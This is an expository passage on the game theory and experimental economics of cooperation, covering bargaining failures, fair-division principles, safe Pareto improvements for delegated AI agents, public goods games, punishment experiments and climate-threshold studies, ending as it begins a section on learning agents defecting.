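A party may also keep quiet because the other side could use the truth against it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in the sale of information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once the buyer has seen it, there is no need to buy it. The usual legal remedies are patents and confidentiality agreements, but a patent makes an invention public, which helps competitors find a way around it, and a confidentiality agreement may require costly monitoring and lawsuits.

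Japan faced a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Russia might have offered more if it had known this, and most historians think Japan would have compromised. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

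In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) suggest that AI agents could solve this problem by committing to forget what they have seen. A buyer could send an AI agent to inspect information inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that the computer's owner can't look into. The seller could verify which program was running there. If the agent decided not to buy, the program would delete everything it had read. Schlegel and Sun apply the same idea to war. Each country would send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals would negotiate based on what they saw and then forget it, which human generals could do only with a hypothetical pill.

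Schlegel and Sun support the idea with game theory and examples, not experiments. They acknowledge that researchers have broken into such hardware, for instance by observing its timing and memory use. Forgetting also can't help if an inspection doesn't reveal what the other side needs to know. In the ultimatum example, A needs to know how much B fears war, which it can't learn by counting B's weapons.

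An agent's ability to forget doesn't always benefit the other side either. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a shop sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the item at the same amount each day, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the customer, it charges 0.3 on the first day and doubles the price on the second if the customer bought. Customers who value the item at less than 0.6 therefore don't buy on the first day, and the shop earns 0.45 on average. If the shop visibly forgets, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average. But if the item costs nothing to make, the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so the two together are slightly worse off.

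### Would smarter agents do better?

Smarter agents could avoid some of these failures. The midpoint rule has many equilibria, and Schottmüller cites work showing that their average gains range from zero to 9/64. Agents who reason and communicate well might agree to play the best one. They might also misjudge military strength less often. Fearon suspects that such errors explain more disagreements about strength than private information does. If private information were often the cause, leaders should sometimes conclude from an opponent's firmness that their own side is weaker than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their beliefs about an opponent's willingness to fight.

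Intelligence and communication can't remove all of the loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed perfectly rational traders who could exchange any messages, and the highest expected gain from trade was still 9/64. Agents could do better only if one of the theorem's conditions didn't hold, for example if they could verify each other's values, as programs that can read each other's code might.

Buyers and sellers can sometimes gain more from trade when they know less about what the object is worth to them. In one of Schottmüller's examples, the buyer learns only whether the object is worth more than 1/3 to them, and the seller only whether it is worth less than 2/3. If both answers are yes, they trade at 1/2. The average gain is 4/27, or 89 per cent of the maximum possible 1/6, compared with 84 per cent when both know their exact values. Somewhat finer information raises this to 97.5 per cent.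 Vague knowledge leads to a few bad trades, but it gives each side less to lie about. However, each side would like to know more. A buyer who found out that the object was worth only 0.4 to them would refuse to pay 0.5.

A mediator who controls what the two sides learn can do better still. Schottmüller describes a "shuttle diplomacy" procedure, devised by Piero Gottardi and Claudio Mezzetti, in which a mediator goes back and forth between the sides and tells each a little more about its own value on every visit. What one side learns depends on what the other has already learned. The procedure achieves all the gains from trade, but only if neither side knows its own value when the talks begin.

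## Why do agents fail to agree on how to divide the gains?

Two agents that trust each other, can enforce any deal and have no secrets still have to choose a deal. Usually many deals would capture all the available gains, but among these, a deal that is better for one agent is worse for the other. If each agent holds out for a deal it prefers, they can end up with no deal at all.

### Too many equilibria

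Game theorists study this problem with the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is the division game from the first section, except that the parties can claim any amount. Say they have 10 to share. If their demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing.

Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium. If B demands 3, A does best by demanding 7, since asking for more would get A nothing and asking for less would leave part of the surplus unclaimed. The same reasoning applies to 5 and 5, or 1 and 9. Both parties demanding all 10 is also an equilibrium, because a party whose opponent demands everything gets nothing whatever it asks for.

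Parties that don't know which split to expect can clash often. In the earlier version, with a surplus of 4 and claims of 1, 2 or 3, one equilibrium has each party claiming 3 two-thirds of the time and 1 otherwise. They clash, by both claiming 3, in four of every nine meetings. Each gets 1 on average, so together they lose half of the surplus.

An obvious even split can prevent such clashes, but when the parties' positions differ, several outcomes may stand out for different reasons.

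### Two principles of fair division

The parties could also agree on a general principle for choosing a deal. Nash proposed one in 1950, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another in 1975. To compare them, suppose A and B can reach any pair of payoffs in the area with corners (0, 0), (0, 10), (5, 10) and (10, 0), where A's payoff comes first. If they fail to agree, both get 0. The efficient deals lie on the edge from (5, 10) to (10, 0), where B loses 2 units for each unit A gains.

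Both solutions satisfy three axioms:

- **Efficiency.** No other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are identical, they get the same payoff.
- **Independence of scale.** Measuring one party's payoffs in different units doesn't change which deal is the solution.

Nash added a fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the parties lose options they wouldn't have chosen anyway, their choice should stay the same.

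These four axioms are enough to find Nash's solution here. If B could get up to 20, the available payoffs would form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 20) and (10, 0). Halving B's payoffs makes this triangle symmetric, so each party gets 5, which is (5, 10) in the original units. The example includes only the part of the triangle where B gets at most 10. The deal (5, 10) is still available there, so it remains the solution. Nash proved that his axioms always lead to the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over no agreement, which here is 5 × 10 = 50.

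One may object that B gets its maximum while A gets only half of its own. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth axiom with monotonicity, which requires that B not end up with less when new options leave A's maximum unchanged and raise the most B could get at some levels of A's payoff without lowering it at any. Nash's solution can violate this. If the corners of the set of possible payoffs are (0, 0), (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) and (10, 0), Nash's solution gives each party 7.5. If the deal (10, 7) then becomes available, along with lotteries between it and the others, the solution moves to (10, 7), and B's payoff falls from 7.5 to 7.

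Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms give each party the same fraction of its maximum gain. In the main example, both could get at most 10, so each gets two-thirds of that, or 6.67. Two other common principles don't break the tie:

| Principle | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest product of gains (Nash)** | 5 | 10 |
| **Equal fractions of the maximum (Kalai–Smorodinsky)** | 6.67 | 6.67 |
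| **Largest total** | 5 | 10 |
| **Most for whoever gets least** | 6.67 | 6.67 |

If A holds to Kalai and Smorodinsky's principle and B to Nash's, A demands 6.67 and B demands 10. A can get at most 5 if B gets 10, so they reach no deal and both get nothing. If each instead adopted the principle that favours the other, A would ask for 5 and B for 6.67, and B would miss out on a further 3.33 that it could have had without reducing A's payoff.

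### When learned policies follow different norms

Separately trained AI systems could have the same problem. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use "normative disagreement" for cases where developers train their agents on incompatible principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. In their simplest example, two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Maximizing the total payoff favors Bach, maximizing the smaller payoff favors Stravinsky, and maximizing the product of the players' average payoffs favors a single coin toss to decide for both, which gives 3 times 1.5.

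Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four environments, using two learning methods designed to encourage cooperation. Two of these environments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, had only one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, players on a grid hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The other two were a repeated version of the concert game and an asymmetric Coin Game. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and one player gains more from this than the other. A principle that penalises inequality therefore lets the player who gains less sometimes take a different coin alone.

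In the first two environments, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the other two, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if they followed the same principle, and much worse if they followed different ones. The effect was large for one of the methods in the asymmetric Coin Game. Scores ranged from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best possible result by at least one of the principles. Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that penalised inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 when the roles were reversed. This may be because each agent insisted on a principle that favoured itself in the first arrangement and its partner in the second.

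Stastny and colleagues then made agents that could follow either principle. When such an agent detected that its partner was following the other principle, it chose again at random between the two instead of punishing its partner. When two of these flexible agents played each other, they scored 0.91. But a flexible agent ends up following a rigid partner's principle, so a developer who expects others to build flexible agents has a reason to build a rigid one. The experiments were also easier than many real negotiations, because the agents knew each other's rewards and had only two principles to consider.

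### Self-serving judgements of fairness

People tend to believe whatever favours them is fair. In a study by the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis, people considered the pay of two workers, one who had worked ten hours and another who had worked seven. On average, they thought the ten-hour worker should get $35.24 if they were that worker, but $30.29 if the other person was.

This bias can prevent agreement even if both sides negotiate in good faith. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes a player who thinks it fair to give at most eight chips and another who thinks it fair to accept at least twelve. The economist George Loewenstein told the magazine that people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair.

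In Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, pairs of negotiators faced a strike that cost both sides money until they settled. Strikes lasted longer when the negotiators' judgements of a fair outcome were more biased. This doesn't prove that the bias caused the delay, since stubborn people might be both more biased and slower to settle.

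Later experiments provide better evidence of cause. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews studies in which people played plaintiff and defendant and read the same case materials. Of the pairs who knew their roles before reading, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned their roles afterwards. The facts and the money at stake were the same, so the difference seems to come from how people interpret the evidence once they know which side they are on. Babcock and Loewenstein also report that correcting this bias reduces failed negotiations, and that they found it among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

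### Why a longer future can prolong a dispute

As repeated games show, agents who expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep an agreement. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that they also have more reason to hold out for a better one. States usually have to agree on a treaty before they can enforce it, and its terms matter more when they expect it to last longer.

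In Fearon's model, two states each prefer a different one of two possible deals. Both are worse off than under either deal until one gives in and accepts the deal it likes less. Suppose a state's preferred deal is worth 1 a year to it, the other deal 0, and no deal −5, and that the states discount future payoffs by 10 per cent a year. Getting its preferred deal for ever is then worth 1/0.1 = 10 more to a state than getting the other one, while each year of holding out leaves it 5 worse off than giving in would. A state is just willing to keep waiting if its rival gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year. If both states give in at this rate, the dispute lasts one year on average.

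A lower discount rate has much the same effect as a higher continuation probability. If the states discount the future by only 2 per cent, getting the better deal becomes worth 50, but holding out still costs 5 a year. Each state therefore waits even if its rival gives in at a rate of only 0.1 a year, and the average dispute lasts five years. The model also has equilibria in which one state gives in at once, so Fearon predicts long standoffs only in some cases.

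World trade talks fit this account. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only shortly before the American negotiators' legal authority expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. But researchers can't tell from negotiations like these whether bargaining is a bigger obstacle than enforcement. As Fearon points out, states may not negotiate seriously when they expect that no deal could be enforced, so researchers who study negotiations miss those cases.

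The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals. Most bargaining models predict that states would agree immediately if they could offer any compromise and knew each other's payoffs. If payoffs are private, standoffs can last a long time even when compromise is possible, because a state can show that it needs better terms by holding out.

### When the prize cannot be divided

Compromise is hardest when only one party can have the thing in dispute, such as a throne or a holy site. If the $100 prize from the previous section could not be divided, fighting would still be worth $30 on average to each side, so neither would give up the prize for nothing.

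A side payment could solve this. If A takes the prize and pays B anything between $30 and $70, both do better than by fighting. They would still have to agree on the amount, which is another demand game. They could instead toss a coin for the prize, which is worth $50 to each on average. But the loser gets nothing and would rather fight, so the toss works only if its result is binding. Powell therefore treated indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. If the parties have a second dispute of similar importance, each could win one, though they may disagree about who wins which.

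A lottery can give the two sides unequal odds. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a lottery that awards a disputed territory to one side with the same probability that it would have won a war. Each side keeps the chance it would have had in a war and avoids the losses from fighting. But the two sides have to agree on what that chance is to set up the lottery.

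### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for changes that would leave nobody worse off, even if the parties couldn't predict what would happen without those changes. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, discover oil in the desert between them. Each appoints a delegate to decide whether to claim the desert and whether to send an army. Sending an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so by default both delegates send one. If both also claim the desert, the countries go to war.

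The countries can instead agree to give their delegates two new instructions. The delegates may send only an unarmed leader, and they must treat an outcome where both claim the desert as just as bad as a war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, since a country that disarmed alone would be open to invasion. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| | With armies | Unarmed: payoffs the delegates act on | Unarmed: actual payoffs |
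|---|---|---|---|
| **Both claim the desert** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland claims it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia claims it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither claims it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first two columns are identical, so the delegates should make the same claims as before. If those claims would have led to war, both countries now get 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, they get what they would have got anyway. Neither country can end up worse off, and they don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or how likely a war was.

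It matters that the delegates still act as if a clash would be terrible. If they acted on the actual payoffs, each would do better by claiming the desert whatever the other did, so both would claim it and each get 1. Aliceland would be worse off if its delegate would otherwise have won the desert unopposed and got 2.

The argument assumes that the delegates ignore any action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions or the scale of the payoffs. The countries must also be able to see each other's instructions and rely on the delegates to follow them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relaxes the last requirement by studying commitments that the other side can check only afterwards.

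Oesterheld's first version of the idea, from 2016, was about threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann later named it a "surrogate goal". An agent starts to care about something harmless, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a certain size. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening something that matters. The agent gives in as often as before, but no real harm follows if the blackmailer carries out the threat. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identified private information as an obstacle, because the two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the blackmailer.

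### Would each side agree to one?

Parties may still refuse to join such an arrangement, since it could encourage the others to demand more. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied this with computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program keeps its original demands, but if these clash, both switch to a fallback that both named in advance. For example, two assistants scheduling a meeting might have three slots to choose from. The first is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, they can fall back on the third.

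DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each party is willing to accept a fallback that gives it the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient deal. The main assumption is that nobody will treat a program more harshly just because it is willing to renegotiate. Accepting the fallback is safe because the other side gains no more from it than from a complete surrender. But the guarantee can be weak. In the example comparing Nash's solution with Kalai and Smorodinsky's, it would give A 5 and B nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that no higher payoff is guaranteed in general.

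The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent's demands may still rise even if it makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. The agent might demand 60 per cent from everyone because it expects most of them to accept a harmless fallback, even though it would have demanded only 50 per cent from an opponent it knew would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether agents need to rule this out. Oesterheld also objects that an arrangement can beat the default without being better than every alternative. If Aliceland expected Bobbesia to back down, for example, it might do better still by ordering its delegate always to claim the desert.

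Newer versions of safe Pareto improvements apply to more situations. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that players can sell the savings from avoiding a clash to an outsider. In its version of chicken, the players get −9 each if neither swerves and 6 in total otherwise. They agree that if neither chooses to swerve, they will avoid the crash but pay the outsider 24. This leaves them with the same −9 each, so their incentives don't change. If each refuses to swerve one time in six, the outsider expects to receive 24/36, or about 0.67, and can pay the players up to that amount in advance. The price must stay hidden until after they have played, because it could reveal what the outsider expects them to do.

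The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to use. Aliceland might prefer a version in which it gets the desert whenever both claim it, while Bobbesia prefers the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country could accept whichever version the other proposes, since it would still do at least as well as by default. But a country that always accepts will get the smaller share when the other insists on its favourite. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe improvement on randomly generated games. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe improvements available much more often, but also tended to make choosing between them harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

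## Why do groups start to cooperate and then stop?

Suppose Anil, Bala and a third farmer, Chitra, share an irrigation channel that needs clearing. Each has one day of labour to spare, which is worth 1 on their own farm. A day spent on the channel is worth 1.5 in total, but all three farms share the benefit equally, so each gets 0.5. Economists call this a public goods game, because nobody can keep the water from a farmer who did none of the work. The table shows one farmer's payoff.

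| | Neither of the others works | One of the others works | Both of the others work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work on the channel** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Stay at home** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Staying at home always leaves a farmer 0.5 better off and each of the others 0.5 worse off. If all three work, each gets 1.5, and if none do, each gets 1. A lone free-rider, who uses the water without helping, gets 2.

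With only two players, each can respond to a defection by defecting. In a larger group, this retaliation also hurts the members who cooperated. If Chitra stays at home one year and Anil retaliates by staying at home the next, Bala loses 0.5 and may conclude that Anil is also a free-rider.

### Does a larger group make it worse?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are less likely than small ones to act in their common interest, unless members are forced to take part or rewarded for it. Suppose lobbying would cost 10 and win an industry a subsidy of 40, shared equally among its firms. With three firms, each would get about 13.3, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for all the lobbying itself. With five firms, each would get only 8, so none would gain by paying the full cost. If the subsidy were instead shared in proportion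 to business, a firm that did half of the industry's business would get 20. It would pay for the lobbying, and the other four would benefit for free. Olson thought large groups such as trade unions survive by offering things that only members can have, or by making membership compulsory.

The argument is strongest when members have to share a fixed benefit. If 30 farmers used the channel and a day's work was still worth 1.5 in total, each would get back only 0.05 from their own day's work. But a lighthouse is as useful to each ship when 30 ships pass as when three do. In a 1994 experiment, the economists Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams kept each member's return from a contribution the same in groups of different sizes. Groups of 40 and 100 contributed at least as large a share of their money as groups of 4 and 10.

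### The commons

The biologist Garrett Hardin described a similar problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow is worth 5 to its owner but eats grass worth 1 to each of the ten. The owner comes out 4 ahead, and the others lose 9 in total. If every herder adds a cow, each gains 5 but loses 10 in grass. Hardin concluded that freedom to use a commons ruins it, and that the remedy is private ownership or coercion that the users accept.

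The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had managed shared resources for centuries without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. In Alanya, in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The rule needed little policing, because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was.

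Ostrom compared such cases with commons that had failed and identified eight "design principles" that the lasting ones tended to follow:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences.
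- Users have cheap ways to settle disputes.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

This evidence shows that users of a commons do not always ruin it. It is weaker evidence that the principles cause success, since stable communities whose members know each other may find it easier both to adopt them and to cooperate. Hardin's argument still applies where nobody can keep newcomers out, as in much of the open sea.

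### Public goods that aren't prisoner's dilemmas

Now suppose the channel carries no water unless at least two farmers clear it. If they do, it is worth 2 to each of the three. If only one of the others works, a farmer gets 2 by joining in and 1 by staying at home. If both others work, the farmer gets 2 by joining in and 3 by staying at home. In one kind of equilibrium nobody works. In another, exactly two farmers work, and each farmer would prefer to be the one who stays at home.

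The political theorist Michael Taylor argued in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987) that many public goods resemble chicken in this way. Chitra could force the other two to do the work by taking a job in town for the season. But if Bala does the same, the channel stays blocked. If clearing it took all three farmers, nobody could free-ride, and they would be in a stag hunt instead.

Sometimes one person's effort is enough. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the channel. Any farmer can remove it at a cost of 1, and removing it is worth 2 to each of them. This is a volunteer's dilemma, in which each farmer would do the work if nobody else would but prefers to leave it to someone else. In the equilibrium where all farmers volunteer with the same probability, each faces a 50 per cent chance that none of the others will. A larger group is then more likely to leave the tree in place, even though the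 benefit to each farmer stays the same. The chance that nobody volunteers is 25 per cent with two farmers, 35 per cent with three and 46 per cent with ten.

### Why contributions decline

In laboratory public goods games, people usually contribute about half of their money at first, and contributions then fall round by round. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) observed this in Zurich with 140 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens a round and could keep them or put them into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Each student would earn 32 tokens if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. The average contribution was 8 tokens in the first round and fell by about 0.6 a round over ten rounds, in all six sessions.

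Cooperation may decline partly because people gradually learn that they do better by free-riding. But learning can't be the only cause, because the economist James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recovered when the experimenter restarted the game.

Another explanation is that many people are willing to contribute only if others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr tested this in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001). They asked 44 students how many tokens they would contribute for each possible average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three members of their group. The students played the game only once, and their answers determined the real contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 per cent matched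 the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more.

Only 4 of the 22 conditional cooperators gave exactly as much as the others, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that this shortfall, together with outright free-riding, makes contributions spiral downwards.

The later experiment tested that explanation by asking students for the same kind of schedule and recording what they gave and expected others to give in each round. On average, students' schedules had them giving about 1 token plus 0.425 times what the others gave. If everyone expected the others to give 8, they would give 4.4. If they then expected 4.4, they would give 2.8, and after that 2.1. Real contributions fell more slowly, partly because people changed their expectations only gradually. Each new expectation was roughly 57 per cent of the old one plus 42 per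 cent of what the others had just given.

Fischbacher and Gächter then ran simulations to find out which part of this process caused the decline. When simulated players contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed near 8. When they followed the students' own schedules, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Giving every player the same average schedule made little difference. So cooperation can collapse without any committed free-riders if most people give slightly less than they expect from others.

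This also means the money payoffs describe many players' motives poorly. Someone who wants to match the others exactly does best by contributing if the others contribute, as in a stag hunt. A group of such people could keep contributing everything or nothing, depending on what they expected of each other at the start.

### Punishing free-riders

When conditional cooperators can respond to free-riding only by giving less, they also hurt the other contributors. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay to reduce a particular member's earnings instead. People punished free-riders heavily, although it cost them money and brought no material benefit. The further someone fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them.

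Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran this kind of experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, with the same tokens and returns as in Zurich. In one version, each player could also spend up to 10 tokens on punishing each of the others. Each token spent took 3 tokens from the person punished, who did not learn who had punished them. The table gives average contributions, out of 20, in seven of the cities.

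| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Nottingham** | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| **Seoul** | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Samara** | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions. The main reason seems to be that some people punished members who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This was rare in Boston but common in Muscat and Athens. Cities with more of it had lower contributions when punishment was possible. Some of it was probably revenge, since people who had just lost money to punishment were more likely to punish contributors in the next round.

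Punishment of contributors was more common in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging and where the rule of law was weaker. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside strong norms and courts, and so can't easily replace them. But the evidence is correlational and comes from 16 groups of students, so it doesn't show that weak courts cause people to punish contributors.

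### Who pays to punish?

Punishment is a public good. In the game above, suppose that spending 1 token on punishing a free-rider makes that person contribute 2 more tokens in the next round. Each member then receives 0.8 tokens from that contribution. The punisher loses 0.2 overall, while the two bystanders each gain 0.8 without paying anything. Together, the three would gain 2.4 tokens at a cost of 1, but each would rather someone else paid, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

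Punishing alone could be worthwhile if it raised contributions for long enough, but not in the last round, when there are no later contributions to gain. Players who care only about money won't punish then, so the threat of punishment isn't credible in that round or, by backward induction, in any earlier one. Punishing people who fail to punish doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to pay for that too. But punishment costs less once most people cooperate, because someone whose threat to punish is credible rarely has to carry it out.

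In experiments, people often pay to punish others because they are angry, and by their own standards the punishment is worth the money. Lasting commons tend to rely on a more dependable motive than anger. In some Japanese villages that Ostrom described, guards who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land could demand money and sake from the offender, so they had their own reason to keep watch.

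Even when people are willing to pay to punish others, punishment can cost more than it brings in. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on punishment to date, with 7,100 online participants. The experiment covered 360 versions of the game, which differed in 14 ways, including group size (2 to 20 people), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could chat. Each version without punishment was paired with one that differed only in allowing it.

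In the first wave of games, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had. But on average, the costs of punishing and being punished outweighed the gains from higher contributions. On a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everyone contributes everything), net earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, the fall was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and could have been due to chance. The effect varied widely between versions of the game. In the second wave, where the estimates for each version were more precise, punishment lowered earnings by 44 per cent in one version and raised them by 29 per cent in another.

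Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict the second. None of the 553 people who attempted the same predictions did better than the model, and the 53 academics among them did no better than the rest. Whether players could communicate was more than three times as important to the predictions as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could talk. The price and severity of punishment, which researchers have studied much more, hardly mattered.

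### Why talking helps

Letting people talk also raises cooperation, even without punishment. The economist David Sally combined the results of experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that it raised cooperation by 40 percentage points or more. A 2010 meta-analysis by the psychologist Daniel Balliet found a similarly large effect, which was stronger for face-to-face conversation than for written messages, and stronger in larger groups.

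Conditional cooperators give more when they expect others to, so a promise can matter a great deal to them even if nobody can enforce it. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that in games with punishment, conversation may also help a group agree on what it expects of members and whom to punish, although their experiment didn't test this explanation.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Groups can cooperate very well when they know exactly how much they need to do and falling short would be disastrous. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150, each member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged to buy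 a number of chips themselves, but neither was binding.

When groups knew the threshold was 150, 8 of 10 reached it. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought only 77 chips on average. Nine of the 10 were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93 per cent chance. Making both the threshold and the loss uncertain had much the same effect.

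An uncertain threshold brings back the incentive to free-ride. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine members buy 135 chips, the tenth can prevent a €15 loss by buying the last 15, at a net cost of €5.25. If every threshold from 100 to 200 is equally likely, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only about 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, but a €1 chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 it pays back, even though the chip is worth €2 to the ten members together.

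With these payoffs, a member has reason to help the group reach safety only if the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips or less. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), using narrower ranges around the same average.

| Possible thresholds | Value to one member of a lower risk from one more chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
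|---|---|---|
| **145 to 155** | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| **140 to 160** | €0.75 | 0 of 10 |
| **135 to 165** | €0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| **100 to 200** | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

With thresholds of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Uncertainty also made students less likely to keep their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but only 18 per cent did when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

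Better science could in principle restore cooperation by narrowing the range in which the threshold might lie. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave groups a surprise warning halfway through a ten-round game. Contributions rose if the warning placed the threshold within 10 per cent of its expected value, but not if the margin was 30 per cent, and even the more precise warning didn't reliably prevent disaster.

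Knowing the threshold may not be enough if reaching it is expensive. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a similar game with 750 people in groups of five. All 25 groups reached a known threshold when members had to give half of their money on average, but only 64 per cent did when members had to give three-quarters. When the threshold was uncertain, the share of groups that gave three-quarters fell to 28 per cent. Uncertainty had no significant effect on contributions when the required amount was half, perhaps because the range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier repeated games.

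Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend treaties that change the incentives directly instead of relying on fear of a threshold. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. A country that would lose more from these restrictions than it would gain by free-riding has reason to join, as long as it expects enough others to do the same.

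## Why do learning algorithms settle on mutual defection?

A computer program that learns from scratch has none of the norms, expectations or occasional anger that people bring to a social dilemma. In reinforcement learning, a program, called an agent, tries actions and receives numerical rewards. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to take the actions that earned more reward more often. When two such agents learn at the same time in a prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting, although both would earn more if both cooperated.

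### Why each step leads towards defection

Suppose two agents run the farms of Anil and Bala. Anil's agent cooperates with probability *p* and Bala's with probability *q*. With the payoffs from the first section, Anil's agent expects a reward of

1 − *p* + 2*q*.

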